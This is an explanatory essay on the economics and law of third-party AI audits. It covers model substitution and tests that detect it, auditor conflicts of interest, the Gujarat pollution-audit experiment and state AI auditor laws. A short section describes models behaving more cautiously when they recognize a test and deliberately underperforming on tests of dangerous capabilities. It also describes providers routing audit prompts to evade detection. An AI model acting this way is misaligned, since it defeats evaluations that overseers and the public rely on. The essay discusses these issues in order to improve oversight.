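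Suppose a safety team has 100 hours a week to divide between testing models before release and watching AI agents in use, and the auditor examines only the testing. Both tasks matter equally, and the benefit of each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour helps less than the last. The best split is 50 hours each, for a total benefit of 14.1. If the audit makes the provider care twice as much about testing as about watching agents, it will spend 80 hours on testing and 20 on watching, and the total benefit will fall to 13.4.

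Safety has fallen by about 5%, although the auditor can truthfully report that testing has improved. The provider would have to add 11 hours a week to restore the earlier level of safety. But audits often bring in extra money, so the net effect could be positive or negative.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who can't measure an important task may do better to weaken the rewards for the tasks it can measure. Auditors can instead examine more tasks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside assessments of AI companies as of December 2025 and found that they mostly concerned what models can do and, increasingly, tendencies such as deception. Risk governance, safety culture and controls on the wider platform received comparatively little attention. If Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model is right, a provider under pressure would cut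 back on these neglected areas first. The report recommends auditing the company as a whole.

Better technology may let auditors measure more. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe* that AI is making verification cheaper and more continuous. But he warns that "the metric is not the mission", since a system that measures productivity may raise output while encouraging burnout. A provider that works toward a safety score could likewise improve the score without becoming much safer.

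### When the model changes after the audit

An audit describes a model at one point in time, and Brundage and colleagues note that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside evaluators access to assess them again. This is one reason to put an expiry date on an audit's conclusions. Most updates are not meant to deceive, but in model substitution a company advertises one model and secretly answers some requests with a cheaper one.

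*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) treats substitution as a standard case of moral hazard. A smaller model costs less to run, and the customer sees only the text it returns and bears the loss if that text is worse. Research on substitution is mainly about customers not getting what they paid for, but substitution also makes audits less useful, because customers can learn very little about one model from an audit of another sold under the same name.

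Customers' software usually reaches a model through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several ways to identify a model from the outside. The simplest, asking the model, fails because the company can add a hidden instruction to give another name, and because models rarely give correct details about themselves. Questions about size and numerical precision got correct answers less than 5% of the time.

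They also trained software to recognize a model's writing style, a method earlier researchers had used to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. When the substitute was the same model with its numbers stored less precisely, a common way to save computing power, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing.

Statistical tests work better when the tester has a trusted copy of the advertised model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to an API and to a reference copy, and measured whether answers from the same source resembled each other more than answers from different sources did. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test's median chance of detecting a distortion was 77.4%. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from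 those of Meta's released weights. These differences don't prove cheating, since a company may compress a model or add a watermark without intending to deceive.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another test. According to *DiFR* (2025), the tester takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the API's answer among them. If both are the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. If the ranks bunch together, the API is probably running something else.

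Honest companies complicate all this because they run the same model with different settings, such as how much randomness to allow. *API-TAIL* (2026), from a company called TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that tries to allow for this:

1. The tester sends 200 prompts and uses its own copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is.
2. It adjusts the copy's randomness setting until the answers are, on average, as surprising as they should be. This absorbs honest settings, which tend to shift all the answers together.
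3. It counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and flags the service if there are more of them than honest settings would plausibly produce.

The 200 requests cost less than $0.16. Across 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When one answer in ten came from a substitute, the test flagged the service at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. The two older tests, adapted so that they also allowed for honest settings, detected nothing at that rate. *API-TAIL*'s test also failed completely in one of the other three cases, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, and doubling the number of requests didn't help. The company created all the substitutions itself by mixing answers from different models, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real providers substitute models.

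Outsiders can run these tests on models whose weights anyone can download, but they can test the closed models that the largest American companies sell only if the provider gives the auditor a copy to compare against.

The clearest signs of model substitution come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 services from three companies that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which uses carefully chosen prompts to identify a model from its answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical questions through Google's own API, and about 37% through the resellers. A fingerprint is only probabilistic evidence. Most resellers of this kind are also anonymous individuals with little reputation to lose, so the result is weak evidence about the major providers,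 but it does suggest that sellers are tempted to substitute models when nobody checks.

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem with "skills", packages of instructions and tools that people install for AI agents. A developer can submit a harmless skill for review and alter it after approval. The paper's system records a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved version, and the software that loads the skill checks it against that record each time. The system was 95.1% accurate against this attack. It works because the skill's developer does not control the loading software, but a provider that hosts its own model controls both the model and any software that would check it.

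### When the provider or the model recognizes a test

A company that substitutes models could also try to identify the auditor. Cai and colleagues describe how it would compare incoming prompts with known test questions, send the matches to the advertised model and send everything else to a cheaper one. It could also substitute less often when a pattern of requests looked like an audit. Auditors can respond by writing new questions that resemble ordinary ones and sending them from ordinary accounts.

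Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, without anyone at the provider arranging it. Test prompts often differ from what real users write, and a model that responds to the difference may be more cautious under test than in use. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which Brundage and colleagues expect to become more likely as AI systems become more capable. The auditor would then report the test result accurately but be wrong about the product, even if the provider had been honest. More tests of the same kind would not fix this, so the auditor would have to make its tests hard to distinguish from real use or look at records of real use.

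### Paying for quality that the buyer cannot see

A customer that can't reliably detect a cheaper model may still be able to make it unprofitable for the provider to use one, but the cost of inspection makes this difficult. In an example from Saig and colleagues, a better model costs the provider 1 more to run and is worth 2 more to the customer, but the customer must spend 1 to check which model it got. If the customer never inspects, the provider uses the cheap model. If the customer always inspects, it pays 1 more for the better model and 1 for the inspection, so it gains nothing.

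One proposal is for the customer to start with a cheap, rough check and pay for an expensive one only after certain results. The customer commits in advance to which results will trigger the second check and how much it will pay in each case.

They tried this on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts with judgments of how well different models answered them. The provider could choose among three OpenAI models. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, which was informative because the cheapest model tended to write longer answers than the most expensive one. Under the best contract, the customer paid $0.03 for a long answer without further inspection. The customer inspected short answers and paid $0.47 for each one judged better than a reference answer. These terms made the most expensive model the most profitable choice for the provider. Assuming a good answer was worth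 $2, the customer gained $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract without selective inspection.

In a second case, models fixed software bugs and the customer ran two tests, with the option of running eight more. When tests were cheap, the best contract had the customer run the extra tests after both initial tests passed, which resembles the earlier advice to check reassuring safety reports. As tests became more expensive, the best contract called for the extra tests only after both initial tests failed, and finally not at all.

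Random inspection could lower the cost further, but the mathematics leads to an absurd contract in which the customer almost never inspects and promises an enormous payment when it does. The paper avoids this with restrictions such as not letting a provider earn more after an inspection than without one.

The main limitation for safety is that the customer pays for quality that shows up in individual answers. A contract like this could deter a provider from switching to a less capable model. It would do much less about a model that answered ordinary questions just as well but also helped the rare user who was planning a terrorist attack. The customer also needs enough bargaining power to set its own payment terms, and few customers have that.

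### Why relying parties stop checking

Customers also have a moral hazard problem, because checking is costly and its benefits are shared. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same model, and a $50,000 test by any one of them would prevent $1 million of expected harm, or $10,000 at each hospital. The test is worth running, but no hospital will run it alone. Like the provider that bears only a tenth of the damage from an accident, each hospital would receive too little of the benefit to justify paying for the precaution.

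*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) sets up a game for AI agents with the same structure. Each agent's task contains a hidden unsafe option that only another agent can reveal, and that other agent must pay to reveal it.

An audit makes this worse because it reduces the harm each customer expects to prevent by testing. If the hospitals believe the audit removed 90% of the risk, the value of the test to each drops from $10,000 to $1,000. A hospital that would have run a smaller test for $5,000 no longer does. Skipping the test is sensible if the audit is as good as the hospitals believe, but dangerous otherwise.

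Many customers already do little checking. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites figures showing that fewer than half of organizations monitor the AI systems they use for accuracy, drift and misuse, and that only 9% of small firms do. Only 9% of AI-based medical tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after release. These figures don't show that audits caused the neglect, since small firms may lack the money and expertise to monitor their systems.

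Brundage and colleagues see a benefit in businesses and government agencies relying on one good shared audit, because most of them could not evaluate a frontier model well themselves. This is reasonable where their separate checks would duplicate each other, but an audit of catastrophic risk would not cover, for example, how a model summarizes a hospital's patient notes. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for separate assessments of how models behave in particular high-risk settings, but a customer who sees the word "audited" may skip them.

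### Two checks on the same evidence

Even customers who keep checking may add little if they rely on the same records as the auditor. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faults. If they miss them independently, only 1% of faults escape both. But if half of each check's misses have a common cause, such as test runs that the provider left out of the records, at least 5% of faults escape both, however carefully each check is done.

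Let γ be the probability that a fault falls in the gap, and q the probability that a check misses a fault outside it. A single check misses γ + (1 − γ)q of all faults, and a number k of checks together miss

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

With γ = 0.05 and a miss rate of 10% for each check, q is about 0.053, and about 5.3% of faults escape both checks. More checks of the same records can't bring that share below 5%.

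| Added to a first check that misses 10% | Faults that escape every check |
|---|---|
| An independent check that misses 10% | 1% |
| An independent check that misses 30% | 3% |
| An independent check that misses 50% | 5% |
| A check of the same records that misses 10% | 5.3% |
| Ten checks of the same records, each missing 10% | 5% |

A check that misses half of all faults is therefore slightly more useful than an excellent second look at the same records, as long as it uses different evidence. The earlier example of the shrinking internal team also assumed that the team and the auditor miss faults independently. With a 5% shared gap, the share of faults that both the weakened team and the auditor miss rises from 12% to 14%.

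Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use the same formula, which they take from reliability engineering. Engineers call it a common-cause or common-shock model and use it for backup systems that may fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander worry most about failures caused by shared technology. An auditor with a million transcripts to read will probably use an AI model, and if that model belongs to the same family as the one under audit, it may have the same blind spots.

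The model is calibrated with an experiment in which nine AI judges, from seven model families, together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. If each judge missed 10% of faults, that would imply a shared gap of at most 4.6%, close to the 5% assumed above. The comparison is loose because the judges graded text and did not conduct audits.

Ghanem and Al-Bander then work through an example audit of an AI agent that checks invoices. When an internal team uses a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs, the audit finds and reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. When an outside firm uses different technology and tamper-resistant records, the figure is between 77% and 90%, depending on the type of fault. These percentages follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, so they illustrate the argument but are not evidence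 for it.

One proposal grades an audit on who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit by a regulator-appointed auditor gets the bottom grade if the auditor runs the provider's own model on the agent's own reports. The grades do not measure completeness, so each record must also state what it covers and what it leaves out.

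### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of over-reliance comes from aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe in March 2017.

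The FAA has too few staff to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. It has delegated work this way for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the arrangement failed.

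In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this. They were not obliged to tell the agency, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did. In 2013, one of these representatives agreed with a decision to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, because Boeing feared that calling it new would increase costs and lead to more certification work and pilot training. In 2016, another representative asked within Boeing what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data. That concern did not reach the FAA either, and both repeated activation and faulty sensor data contributed to the crashes.

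In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general reached similar conclusions in 2021. The FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the program's structure did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were adequately independent.

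The FAA was nominally a second check on Boeing's work, but it relied on what Boeing's staff chose to pass on. Anything they left out was also missing from the FAA's account, and airlines and pilots then relied on the certificate. Neither inquiry tested whether Boeing would have been more careful without a regulator to satisfy, so the case is stronger evidence about the FAA's reliance on Boeing than about any effect on Boeing's own care. Delegation had also been used for decades alongside what the inspector general called an excellent safety record. It failed here when employees who knew about a danger had no duty to report it to the regulator and some reason not to. An AI auditor who depends on the provider's internal safety team for test results could easily end up in the FAA's position.

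### The case that audits strengthen internal teams

The opposing view is that an outside auditor makes internal safety teams more powerful. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies press these teams to narrow their tests or approve a release early to meet a deadline. *The Watchtower Imperative* similarly argues that internal evaluations tend to confirm that a product is ready to launch when they should be looking for failures. An executive can quietly overrule an employee, but doing so is riskier when an outside auditor is about to record the employee's concern. The OpenAI staff whose security warnings executives reportedly ignored might have fared better with an auditor's support.

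Brundage and colleagues also suggest that a company expecting an outside review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. They cite tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes, which found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Many in the Brundage group work for organizations that audit or evaluate AI, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The examples are real, but they don't show whether the companies' own teams looked more or less carefully for problems because they expected outside tests.

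Both effects could occur at the same company. An internal team might gain influence over releases while losing part of its testing budget, or prepare thoroughly for an audit and neglect everything the audit doesn't cover.

No published study appears to have measured either effect at an AI company, or whether customers check less after an audit. There is some evidence from other industries, including a field experiment in Gujarat, India, in which factories polluted less after reforms gave their auditors reason to report honestly. A researcher could measure the effect on an AI company's internal team by planting known faults in test versions of a model and comparing how many the team found before and after the company hired an auditor. The White House accord makes that comparison harder because it sets the same deadline, 31 December, for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor. Companies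 that already have safety teams could still record how well those teams perform before the auditors start work.

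## Who selects, pays and supervises the auditor

An auditor who finds a serious fault may decide not to report it. The provider would often prefer that, and under both the White House accord and the Illinois Act the provider can hire a different auditor next year. An arrangement in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor is usually called "auditee-pays", and it is common far beyond AI. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

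### Tirole's model of collusion

The economist Jean Tirole published the classic model of this problem in 1986. In it, a principal (such as a factory owner) employs an agent (a worker) and a supervisor (a foreman). The owner sees how much the worker produces but not whether the job was easy or hard. When the job is easy, the worker can meet the target with little effort and collect the same pay. The foreman sometimes finds proof that the job is easy, and can show it to the owner or hide it, but can't fabricate it.

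Suppose the worker gains $100 if the owner never learns that the job was easy. The worker can then offer the foreman up to $100 to keep quiet, and a foreman whose wage doesn't depend on the report does better by taking the money. To get the truth, the owner has to pay the foreman at least $100 more for reporting an easy job than for reporting nothing. (If the worker offers favors instead, and a favor that costs the worker $100 is worth only $60 to the foreman, a $60 bonus is enough.) Tirole's condition is that the supervisor must earn more by reporting than by staying silent, counting whatever the agent would give for silence.

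Bonuses of this size are expensive, so the owner also has a reason to reduce what the worker can gain from concealment. The owner can do this by making the worker's pay depend less on output, although the worker will then produce less.

In an AI audit, the relying parties are in the position of a factory owner, the auditor is the foreman and the provider is the worker. A factory owner pays the foreman, but when the auditee pays for the audit, the provider pays the auditor. The provider doesn't need to offer a bribe, because the auditor already knows that an unwelcome report could lose it the client.

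### An auditor with a client to lose

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a provider and expects to keep the work for five more years. The auditor then finds a fault that the provider wants to keep quiet. If reporting the fault carries a 60% chance of losing the provider's business, it costs the auditor an average of 0.6 × $5 million = $3 million, ignoring discounting. If the auditor leaves the fault out, there is a 5% chance that somebody will discover the omission. Reporting the fault is therefore more profitable only if the penalty for a discovered omission exceeds $60 million, because 5% of $60 million is $3 million.

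More generally, let V be the future profit from the client, d the chance of losing it after an adverse report, and B anything else the provider would give for silence. Let e be the chance that a suppressed finding comes out, P the penalty if it does, and R any reward for reporting. The auditor gains from honesty if

R + e × P > d × V + B.

P includes fines, damages and the loss of other clients. In the example, R and B are zero.

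A penalty of $60 million is 12 times the total the auditor hoped to earn from this client. A small specialist firm doesn't have $60 million and can't lose more than it owns. If the most it could lose is $20 million, the chance of exposure would have to be above 15%.

Illinois's ban on payments that depend on the audit's results addresses the crudest form of the problem. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to a similar measure, charging for their ratings upfront. But the $3 million in the example comes entirely from work in future years, so a provider can pay this year's fee in full, whatever the report contains, and still withhold the $3 million by not renewing the contract.

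B can also be large. Suppose the fault would delay a release and cost the provider $50 million. The provider could hint at a $10 million consulting contract for another part of the auditor's firm, which is far less than the delay would cost. The penalty would then have to exceed $13 million divided by 5%, or $260 million.

Many auditors would report the fault anyway, out of honesty or pride in their work. But providers hire the auditors, so if some auditors are stricter than others and providers can tell which, the strict ones will gradually lose business even if no auditor ever changes a finding for money.

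Reputation is the usual answer to the concern that auditors will favor the companies that pay them. Bruce Barcott of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, writes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor. His example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that signed off on Enron's books and collapsed as a result. But the risk of losing its whole business did not stop Andersen from signing. A partner whose career depends on one big client may also see the risk differently from the firm, because the partner bears only part of the loss if the firm collapses.

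Some evidence from credit ratings suggests that the prospect of gaining or losing business affects a rater's judgment. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one charging the companies and the other charging investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one that charged the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### The Gujarat experiment

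The best evidence on the effects of changing these incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to have an annual environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

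The scheme already had safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports. Everyone involved still thought the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory, cost roughly $800. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely read them. Industry then sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them, and lost.

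Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned 233 of them at random to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
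- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not where they would take place.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

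Near the end of the second year, the researchers also made back-checks at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let them compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and dust from boilers. The back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

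Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The same audit firms often worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones, or from extra income that let a firm do better work everywhere. Some false reporting remained. For soot and dust, 39% of the auditors' readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

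About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at the others, mainly because of less water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

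The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the factories that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. The regulator's pattern of penalties probably explains this. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure notices or orders to cut off the electricity. For readings less than 50% over the limit, fewer than 10% of its responses were this severe. Factories seem to have responded to honest audits only where an honest reading was likely to bring a severe penalty.

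Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. They also argue that each part depends on the others. Without back-checks, auditors could pocket the higher fees or pass some of the money back to the factory. Back-checks would do little if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

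They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300, but warn that these figures are far from definitive. The effects might also weaken over a longer period if, for example, the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### A market with six clients

Parts of the Gujarat reform would not work for AI auditing because the market is much smaller. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 firms audited hundreds of factories. Only six companies have signed the White House accord, and probably only a modest number of firms could competently audit them.

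Assignment by an outsider would still work, but the randomness would matter less. With three qualified auditors, a provider could try to win favor with all of them by giving each some consulting work. If two then had conflicts of interest, only the third could be drawn. It matters more that the provider can't dismiss the auditor, which doesn't depend on how many auditors there are. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, as they would with an AI company. A regulator could appoint an auditor for, say, three years and let the provider object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest.

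A central pool would also work for AI providers, provided that contributions are compulsory. If providers could leave, a large one could threaten to withdraw a third of the money. Someone must also decide what a proper audit costs, and there is no established price. The going rate is a bad guide, since the Gujarat factories paid well below the cost of an honest audit.

Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI audits. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutants at the same drain ten days later. A second team at an AI company could rerun a safety test on the same version of the model, but it could not check deployment data this way. Back-checkers also need to be independent of the first auditor. The engineering colleges in Gujarat suited this role because the rules barred them from auditing those factories, so they were not competing for the same clients. University laboratories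 and government AI institutes might do the back-checks for AI audits.

Paying auditors for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with theirs. Such an answer is easy to get for a sulfur dioxide reading but not for a judgment that a company's safety culture is adequate. One solution is to create the correct answer in advance. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 theoretical paper by Rahman in which the principal secretly changes something and checks whether the supervisor reports it. A regulator could have a trusted team plant known faults in a test system or a set of logs, and pay the auditor partly according to how many it reports. This would expose an auditor that misses faults as well as one that suppresses them. But it would need the provider's cooperation, and the provider might tell the auditor where to look.

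Honest reports also need consequences. The Gujarat regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. If the worst an AI provider faces is a fine it can easily afford, better auditing may make reports more accurate without reducing risk.

### Remedies compared

The earlier example, with its $60 million penalty, gives a rough way to compare proposals.

| Change to the arrangement | Auditor's expected loss from an honest report | Penalty needed to make honesty pay |
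|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | $60 million |
| Doubling the auditor's profit, with the provider still choosing | $6 million | $120 million |
| Compulsory rotation, with two years of work left | $1.2 million | $24 million |
| Checks that expose one suppressed finding in five | $3 million | $15 million |
| Both of the last two | $1.2 million | $6 million |
| Assignment by a regulator, with no right to dismiss | None | None, unless the provider offers something else |

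Paying auditors more makes dishonesty more likely if the provider still chooses the auditor, because the auditor then has more to lose by displeasing the provider. Higher pay helps when it comes from a pool and the auditor would lose it for dishonesty. A pool doesn't solve the problem if the provider can still pick which auditor the pool pays.

Rotating auditors limits how much of their future business depends on any one report. It also brings in a successor who may find what the last auditor left out. The Gujarat scheme limited auditors to three years with a client, but they still falsified their reports. Even when they were about to lose a client, they benefited from being lenient because other factories were looking for lenient auditors. Rotation also discards knowledge of the client, and with only three qualified firms, each would soon return to the same client. When the US Congress reformed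 accounting after the Enron scandal, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation, but Congress did not adopt it.

Cooling-off periods address the conflicts of interest of individual auditors. An engineer on an audit team may care less about the audit firm's contract than about a future job with the provider, and penalizing the firm doesn't change that. A ban on joining the provider for 12 months after an audit makes such a job less certain and less valuable, but given what AI companies pay, it would often still be worth the wait. Bans in the other direction keep people who have just left a provider from auditing their own work. Strict bans of either kind shrink the pool of qualified auditors when most of the people who understand frontier models have worked, or will work, for the companies that build them.

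Another remedy is to supervise the auditors. In 2002 Congress put the auditors of public companies under a private nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit, investigates auditors and fines them. In the example, a similar body could raise both the chance of exposure and the penalty. The $3 million incentive would remain, so the body would have to be good at finding suppressed results, and it would need the auditor's working papers to do that. An Illinois developer can forbid its auditor from copying or keeping documents, which might leave an oversight board with little to inspect.

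A public auditor is paid by the state, so it has no client to lose. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine audit regimes from other industries and concluded that the choice between public and private auditors should depend on the kind of audit. They recommended that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical audits that involve looking inside a model, because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and checking a company's claims is expensive. They said private auditors under public oversight could handle governance audits, security audits and tests that only involve prompting a model. They estimated that public bodies in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for their share of the work.

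Public auditors have problems too. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because it thought the state's inspectors were failing to enforce the law. The Federal Aviation Administration delegated work to Boeing's employees because it had too few staff. Government inspectors may also hope for jobs in industry, and an elected official may want a favored company to succeed.

For AI, the best system is probably one in which a regulator assigns the auditor, fees are compulsory, and someone else occasionally repeats the auditor's work. Assignment matters most because it removes the auditor's main reason to stay silent about problems, so moderate penalties are then enough. But the regulator could assign a weak auditor to a company it wants to protect. Publishing the assignment method in advance would make this harder.

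### California's registry and designation laws

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office described them as the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI. The headline is misleading because neither law requires any company to have an audit.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors the agency designates as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Designation is optional, and no company has to hire a designated auditor. Under an earlier version, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, a standing commission would have written the standards for assessing AI systems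 itself. Legislators dropped the commission and gave the remaining work to the existing agency, which must consult working groups that include AI companies' engineers and safety experts.

SB 813 explicitly allows a designated organization to accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not payment that depends on the results. That benchmark is slightly worrying because the market rate in Gujarat paid only for an incomplete audit. The organization must be free of the company's control when it reaches its conclusions. Each year it must also report changes to its funding that bear on its independence.

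The agency must develop procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's designation, including for conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports and poor documentation. An auditor that suppresses a finding could therefore lose its designation. How much that would matter to the auditor depends on whether customers, insurers or later laws come to require designated auditors.

The companion law has more direct force. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A voluntary audit of something that no state law requires would apparently not be covered.

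To register, auditors pay a fee and describe their services, certifications and procedures. They don't have to pass an examination. The main rules on independence are as follows:

- Auditors may not have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one by itself.
- They may not audit systems or controls that they materially helped to design or operate.
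- Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on its audit.
- Nobody may audit work for which they had material responsibility as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months.

An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law has no such ban, so an auditor could start negotiating for a job with the company within days of signing the audit. The agency may adopt additional independence standards, which could restore the ban. However, licensed accountants and their firms automatically satisfy all of these rules if they follow their profession's standards. Complaints about them go to the state's Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing procedures.

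An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, after notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem, and the agency may refer the case to the Attorney General. If a firm audits all six signatories of the White House accord and earns the same $1 million a year from each for five years, losing its registration would cost it at most $30 million. Suppressing a finding saves it $3 million on average, so the threat deters suppression only if more than 10% of suppressed findings are exposed. With only two such clients, the firm has $10 million to lose, and the threshold rises to 30%. Loss of registration is therefore a weaker deterrent in a small market than it sounds, except for large accounting firms with substantial other business in California that depends on their good standing.

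AB 1405 does not provide for routine inspections of auditors' work. The agency may investigate when it receives a complaint, and the public can file complaints on its website. The auditor's own staff know the most about its work, so exposure depends on an employee deciding to speak up. AB 1405 protects these employees well. An auditor may not prevent them from reporting violations to the agency, the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against those who do. Auditors must also keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, so investigators could still examine them long after an audit. AB 1405 would come much closer to meeting Tirole's condition if a regulation added random inspections of those documents.

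### Virginia's study

In 2026, Virginia legislators passed HB 797, which directed the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend legislation, according to the Transparency Coalition. An existing state agency or a new one would issue the licenses. Virginia has not yet set any rules for AI auditors, but if the process goes to plan, legislators should have a licensing bill to consider in early 2027.

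Because Virginia is starting late, it has a chance to do more than certify auditors' competence. A license that only confirms expertise changes just the penalty term in the inequality, because the auditor now has a license to lose. A bill could also let the licensing agency assign auditors to companies, or make random inspections a condition of the license. The commission would have to consider whether auditors would come to Virginia on those terms while California and Illinois let them work for whoever hires them.

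### The ASSURE Act

California may soon go beyond its September laws. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. It would strengthen SB 53, a 2025 law that requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. The summary in her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes "state-assigned embedded evaluators" who would provide independent oversight of large frontier developers, meaning those that spend more than $100 million a year on research and development of frontier AI.

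Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, describes the evaluators as third-party auditors. Unlike the auditors in the Illinois Act, they would be sent by the state and would work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses the bill, subject to some technical corrections, and describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and actual enforcement. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is a co-sponsor and the Assembly's speaker is a co-author, so the bill has a good chance of passing in some form.

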